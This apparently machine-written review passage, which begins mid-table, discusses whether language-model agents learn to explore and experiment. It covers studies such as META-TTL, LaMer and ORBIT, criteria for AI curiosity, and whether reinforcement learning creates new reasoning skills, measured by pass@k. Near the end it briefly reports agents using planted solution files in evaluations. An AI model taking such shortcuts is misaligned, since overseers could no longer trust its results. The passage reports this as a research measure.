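| Held-out tasks | Unimproved instructions | Learned instructions |
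|---|---|---|
| Three text adventures | 0.286 | 0.414 |
| Two websites | 0.722 | 0.766 |
| Telecom customer service | 0.433 | 0.583 |

The kind of environment stayed the same in each case, so the transfer was less distant than from Wordle to a maze. But the adventures had different maps and puzzles, so memorised solutions would have been useless. GEPA, a rival search method, produced instructions full of facts about its training games. When the small Qwen3-4B wrote the advice, GEPA scored 0.198 on the held-out adventures and Lou and colleagues' method scored 0.232. Reinforcement learning on the weights of the advice-writing model raised the score only from 0.168 to 0.174, although it used more than five times as many practice runs.

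The learned instructions for text adventures include a policy for experiments. A test should have "a clear question, a bounded number of commands" and observable criteria for success or failure. Once the agent has a good route, it should "place uncertain tests where failure sacrifices as little reliable score as possible". A model wrote this during the search, and it is close to the trade-off between information and reward that linked training is meant to teach.

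### How far does this count as unprompted?

META-TTL's experiments are prompted, because written instructions to test things govern the advice that the acting agent receives. Nobody had to write those particular rules by hand, but the agent still had instructions.

LaMer and ORBIT train agents without telling them which probes to make, showing them examples of good exploration, or adding a reward for exploring. Both methods do reward early attempts for later successes, a choice meant to make exploration worthwhile. If a probing habit results, it is a product of the training scheme, even though nobody specified the habit itself.

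The prompts also supply part of the strategy. LaMer's prompt instructs the agent to describe its mistakes and write a new plan after every failure. Lin and colleagues emphasise that ORBIT has no instruction to reflect, but its prompt tells the agent to use information from earlier attempts "to succeed faster". Both prompts direct the agent to learn from what has already happened, but neither tells it to seek information.

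LaMer's first attempt is the closest to unprompted, because the agent has not yet reflected and its prompt doesn't mention that other attempts may follow. If the agent gives up reward for information on that attempt, it learned to do so from training. The agent's lower first-attempt success on MineSweeper and Webshop is consistent with this strategy, but the same result would appear if linked training had only made the agent worse at single attempts.

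ORBIT offers an easier way to tell the difference, because its prompt specifies that the agent will get several attempts. An experimenter could instead tell the agent that it has only one. If the agent deliberately uses early moves to prepare for later attempts, it should then play for immediate success and do better on the first attempt. If it plays the same way, it has learned a fixed habit.

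## Is the behaviour genuine meta-learning or a product of the task?

When an agent calls an unfamiliar tool with no arguments and then uses the error message, at least four explanations are possible:

- *Learned strategy:* training gave the model a general way of finding things out, which it adapts to the situation.
- *Recalled routine:* the model is repeating a sequence that is common in human text, such as running a command on its own to see the usage message.
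- *Compliance:* the prompt or scaffold asks for tests, directly or indirectly.
- *No alternative:* the task can't be done any other way, so any agent that keeps acting will seem to experiment.

Only a learned strategy would be meta-learning in the full sense. The explanations can overlap, but they predict different responses when an experimenter changes the set-up:

| Explanation | Names scrambled | Instructions removed | Feedback made useless | Task changed |
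|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | More probes, because guessing is harder | Little change | Probes stop after a few tries | New kinds of probe that suit the new task |
| Recalled routine | Fewer probes, or familiar ones that no longer fit | Little change | Probes continue | Probes only where the task resembles familiar text |
| Compliance | Little change | Far fewer probes | Probes continue | Probes follow the prompt, whatever the task |
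| No alternative | More failed calls, if scrambling hides what the agent needs | Little change | Failed calls continue | Probes vanish once there is an easier way to succeed |

These predictions are inferences, and nobody seems to have made all four changes with the same agent. Scrambling the names can't separate a learned strategy from a lack of alternatives, since both lead to more failed calls. Giving the agent a second way to succeed is more informative. Suppose an agent can finish today's task by guessing, but a test would help with a task it knows is coming tomorrow. An agent with a learned strategy should still run the test, while one that tested tools only because it had to will guess.

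The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model is recalling a routine from its training data. Running a command with no arguments is clearly a routine. Trying each control and watching what changes could also be recalled, since people write about it a lot, but a model that did this sensibly in every new environment would have a general strategy by any reasonable standard. Whether the agent uses the strategy when there is something to learn and stops when there isn't matters more than where the idea came from.

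### Evidence for the four explanations

The scrambled tools that Toh and colleagues built come closest to a task that leaves agents no alternative to testing. But all 15 models faced the same tools, and they ranged from completing every session to quitting almost immediately. Since an agent could always quit, the task alone can't explain why some agents kept testing tools and made good use of the results.

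Some exploration also comes from following instructions, since instructions affect agents' use of planted solution files. The same may be true of what agents do after a test. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* concludes that its planning agent would need dedicated support, such as prompts about beliefs, to revise its beliefs explicitly.

One result from Ríos-García and colleagues seems to count against compliance, but a scaffold that told agents to test every hypothesis could still have a large effect on their behaviour. They fitted a statistical model to agents' success on simulated research tasks. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%. However, they compared just two general-purpose scaffolds, and the figures concern success, not how often an agent ran tests.

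The same study offers better evidence that agents recall routines. Identifying the ions in a sample requires repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses, while running a molecular simulation mostly requires careful execution, yet the agents' reasoning had much the same structure in both. In 53% of runs, the agent made a claim that it never tested, and the rate rose to 63% on the tasks that depended most on hypotheses. An agent that adapted its strategy should have tested more on those tasks. Only 7% of runs included several independent tests of the same hypothesis. The study sorted the agents' steps into only six broad types, though, so it may have missed finer differences.

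A result from Engländer and colleagues also suggests that a familiar tool can trigger a habit. They fine-tuned a copy of Command A Reasoning on software tasks with only a command line. When they then gave it a file-editing tool, which it had never used in that fine-tuning, it became 14% to 48% less likely to use a planted solution it had seen. They infer that the model learned to edit without investigating during pre-training, the initial training on text. It could also have learned this during Cohere's other training before this experiment.

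Evidence that a model has learned a strategy has to come from unfamiliar situations. Training over linked attempts improved performance on some new games, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from better exploration and how much from better use of earlier results.

### Do agents investigate, or only vary what they try?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents vary their sampling but do not investigate. An agent can generate many ideas and try them all without judging which trial would teach it most. They call a system "curious" only if it meets a list of commitments, and illustrate the difference with an agent that studies a new material. Suppose samples of the material sometimes crack, and the cause is either heat or damp.

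- *Predict the environment:* the agent works out what each test would show under each hypothesis. If heat is the cause, a hot, dry sample should crack. If damp is the cause, it shouldn't.
- *Update from interaction:* the hot, dry sample survives, and the agent's later predictions treat damp as the likelier cause.
- *Act to learn:* the agent had picked that test because the two hypotheses disagree about the result. A hot, damp sample would crack under either.
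- *Retain the gain:* the conclusion still guides the agent after the record of the test has dropped out of the text that the model can read.
- *Choose what to investigate:* nobody asked about cracks, but the agent noticed them and decided that the cause was worth finding.

A system that meets the first four commitments is curious about a question someone else set. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity. An agent that merely varies its sampling might come up with the same two hypotheses, but it would test them in an arbitrary order and add each result to its record.

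The commitments don't require the model's weights to change. WorldLLM, one of the systems that Amayuelas and colleagues hold up as an example, keeps the weights fixed. It stores hypotheses about its environment as ordinary sentences, revises them after new observations, and chooses actions using signals such as how badly the hypotheses predicted the results. They contrast it with Voyager, which builds up a library of working code. Nothing in Voyager's design scores predictions about the environment, so it can't choose an action based on what it would learn from the result.

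### Can fixed weights learn?

Amayuelas and colleagues emphasize that an agent's weights are fixed and describe it as sampling from a fixed distribution. This description is misleading because, although the weights don't change during an attempt, each result changes the model's input and so its distribution over possible actions. Similarly, a statistics program's estimates change when someone feeds it new data, even though its code stays the same.

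Amayuelas and colleagues accept most of this. They cite work that treats in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model's predictions shift towards whichever explanation fits the examples. They grant that in-context learning can meet the commitments to predict and to update, but argue that it fails the next two, because the agent acts to earn the task's reward rather than to improve its predictions, and because it loses whatever no longer fits in its context window, the text it can process at once.

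An agent can pursue a task's reward and act to learn at the same time, which the first half of that reply overlooks. The recurrent network that gave up a higher immediate payout to learn from the eleventh slot machine was rewarded in training only for its winnings. If training can produce that behaviour in a small network, nothing in principle prevents it in a language model, although nobody has shown that ordinary agent training reliably produces it.

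Amayuelas and colleagues say little about meta-reinforcement learning, although it is the obvious place to look. They cite Jiang and colleagues' work on linked attempts as part of a line of research that "complicates this picture", but they don't say whether such an agent meets their commitments.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) examines whether an agent could learn to explore if its reward were the improvement in an in-context learner's predictions. The paper proves that, in general environments where actions change what happens next, nobody can compute this reward from the learner's prediction errors without bias. Where actions don't have this effect, such as when choosing which examples to label, the reward converges on the true improvement. Amayuelas and colleagues cite the result as a partial step towards acting to learn. The proof covers only one way of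 rewarding exploration, so it doesn't rule out an agent that learns from task rewards to seek information.

### Must what an agent learns outlast its context?

The requirement that gains outlast the context window looks like a stipulation. A person who investigates something all afternoon and remembers none of it the next day was still curious that afternoon. The requirement also makes curiosity depend on an engineering limit, even though an agent that solves its problem with five well-chosen tests within the window doesn't need a longer memory.

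Amayuelas and colleagues answer that persistence means keeping what was learned available for later actions, rather than storing it. They add that access cannot depend on the observations remaining in the context window, which excludes information that is available only because it is still there. Their own summary of the position is looser. It requires only that an agent retain its model of the domain "throughout the episode", which an agent can do without any other memory if the whole attempt fits in the window.

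It is easier to argue that long investigations require agents to retain what they learn. Agents that lost their earlier reasoning did much worse in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Scaffolds can also provide this memory. Toh and colleagues gave four models a lasting record of what each scrambled tool seemed to do and how confident the model was. When labels changed between tasks, the models completed 14 percentage points more sessions on average with the record than without it. But better storage doesn't show whether an agent chooses its actions in order to learn, which remains an open question.

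### What "not demonstrated" covers

Amayuelas and colleagues say their negative judgements apply only to systems whose parts an outsider can inspect. The verdict "not demonstrated" is for systems in which the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network.

That concession considerably weakens the claim that current agents do not explore curiously. Voyager's scaffold has no component that scores predictions, but the language model inside it might make such predictions and act on them. The same is true of nearly every agent built around a large model. The argument therefore supports only the claim that nobody has shown that current agents explore curiously.

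They suggest behavioural tests for the hidden cases:

- To test prediction, ask the agent to forecast the result of an action before taking it.
- To test updating, compare its forecasts with those of a control agent that didn't see the observations.
- To test retention, clear the context but keep the lasting memory, then clear both.
- To test acting to learn, offer actions of similar value to the task and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one.

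Under the last test, the preference should also disappear when the experimenter removes the internal signal that rewards learning. This works for a system like WorldLLM, which has a separate signal to remove. It doesn't work for a model that task rewards have trained to seek information, because its preference is spread through the same weights as everything else it can do. Making the feedback useless would be a better control for such a model, since any agent that values information should lose interest in an action that no longer provides it.

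### Does reinforcement learning create skills or bring out existing ones?

If agents do have a learned strategy, it matters whether reinforcement learning could have created it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that such training mostly makes a model more likely to produce answers that it could already produce. They measure this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

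$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k .$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem, it has about a 92% chance of solving each one. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%, but with 128 attempts at each, it now solves only one of the two problems.

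Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in several Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Tests on programming and on mathematical questions with images gave similar results.

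Some of the original models' correct answers could be lucky guesses reached by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the hardest problems by hand. In one set of school-level problems, the original model solved 25 problems only rarely, but for 24 of them, at least one of its correct answers had valid reasoning. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two competition problems.

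The results differed when a model learned from a stronger one. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that demonstrations can introduce new patterns of reasoning, whereas the reinforcement learning methods they tested did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs some external structure, such as a curriculum, before reward can help with problems that the model never solves.

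### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest counter-evidence in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026). They wrote 25 functions that transform text, such as one that removes repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it could predict each function's output from its name alone. They then split the functions into two groups, trained the model further on functions from one group, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. The model therefore knew each function in the test but had never practised combining them.

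The table compares three kinds of further training. In the reinforcement learning runs, the only reward was for a correct final answer.

| Further training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers for pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

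Practice on pairs also helped with four nested functions, where accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%. Some of the benefit carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on nested text functions raised this to 35%, although it included no Countdown problems. A version that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

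With five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. With one or two functions, the lead shrank. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier study used problems the original models could already solve sometimes, so training gave them little incentive to learn anything new.

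This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but it is less clear that nesting was a new skill. Llama had surely seen nested functions in ordinary code. Before the further training, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its attempts on three functions. The initial fine-tuning had used only single functions and may have taught it to ignore nesting, in which case the later training partly restored an ability. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial task may not reflect the complexity of real reasoning.

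Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, also argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, but they attribute these to more reliable use of existing skills. They trained models only on single steps of invented algebra systems and found that the models could then solve problems with several steps. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it succeeds in $0.3^5\approx0.24\%$ of attempts. Raising each step to 70% gives $0.7^5\approx17\%$. For practical purposes the model has gained an ability, even though training only improved steps it could already perform. Some individual skills got worse during training.

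That seems to conflict with the table, where single-function training failed. Getting better at individual steps helps only if the model attempts the whole sequence. The algebra models probably already knew they had to carry one result into the next step, whereas Llama often didn't try.

### What this would mean for experimentation

Neither Yue and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues studied models that experiment on an environment. If Yue and colleagues' finding also holds for agents, reinforcement learning can make a model probe more often, but only in ways it already probed occasionally. Any testing method that a trained agent uses, such as tracing moved tools from label to label, should then appear in a large enough sample of the original model's attempts.

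If Yuan and colleagues are right, an agent could build new experimental methods by combining skills it already has. To trace a moved tool, for example, the agent has to recognise a tool by its output, look up its old label and call that label next. Training on tasks that require two of these steps in a row might teach an agent to follow longer chains, and perhaps to use the same approach in other environments. But the agent would need to have the individual skills already, and the training tasks would have to reward combining them.

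Even on the more pessimistic view, training could produce unprompted experimentation. Suppose a model runs a useful test in 1% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. Pass@k with a large $k$ would barely change, because the model could already run the test before training. But the model would have become much more likely to run it, which is what matters when nobody tells it to experiment.

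Yue and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because their models did not interact with an environment, and two later studies tested agents that do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 and the original model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the original did not, and failed one that the original solved.

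The numbers are too small to support Zhai and colleagues' claim that this is a real expansion of ability. If each of the six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three. The comparison with a copy trained on expert examples is more convincing, because the agent trained by reward solved nine questions that the copy couldn't, and the copy solved only one that the agent couldn't. Even so, most of the improvement was in how the agent used what it found rather than in what it searched for.

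In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning kept their lead over the original models as the number of attempts grew, across four interactive benchmarks. To find out why, they put an original and a trained Qwen3-4B in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a simple grid game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%.

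Training had therefore taught the agent to recover from errors, which is useful for experimentation because many experiments fail. This is not evidence that the agent seeks out errors, because the researchers had supplied them. The trained agent's weaker early steps are harder to interpret. The programming measure scores each step by how many tests the code passes, so an agent would get a low score if it submitted a rough program just to see what fails. An agent that had become careless and learned to fix its mistakes afterwards would produce the same pattern.

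### The best case for each side

The case for a learned strategy is strongest for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the typical human tester on nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games, although nobody had told it the rules and its scaffolds didn't prescribe how to test ideas. A fixed routine is unlikely to work so well across so many unfamiliar games. An agent has to explore to play them, but it could do so inefficiently. Reward alone can produce an efficient strategy, as it did in the slot-machine network, and the work on nested functions suggests how a language model might assemble one from skills it already has.

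The evidence that the behaviour comes from the prompt and the task is strongest where agents could choose whether to investigate. Even when prompted to investigate every file, gpt-oss-120b didn't use a complete solution in its working directory in most attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 rarely tracked down tools that had been moved, though they often had the information to do so. A coding agent trained on success alone seldom reproduced the fault before editing. Agents with a general strategy for seeking information should have done better, because in each case looking or testing took little effort and was likely to help.

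The second case is more convincing for the models in those studies. GPT-6 Astra is newer than most of them, and its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are hard to explain without some general skill at experimenting. But an agent can't win those games without exploring, so the results don't show how often Astra would run a test when a plausible guess might be enough.
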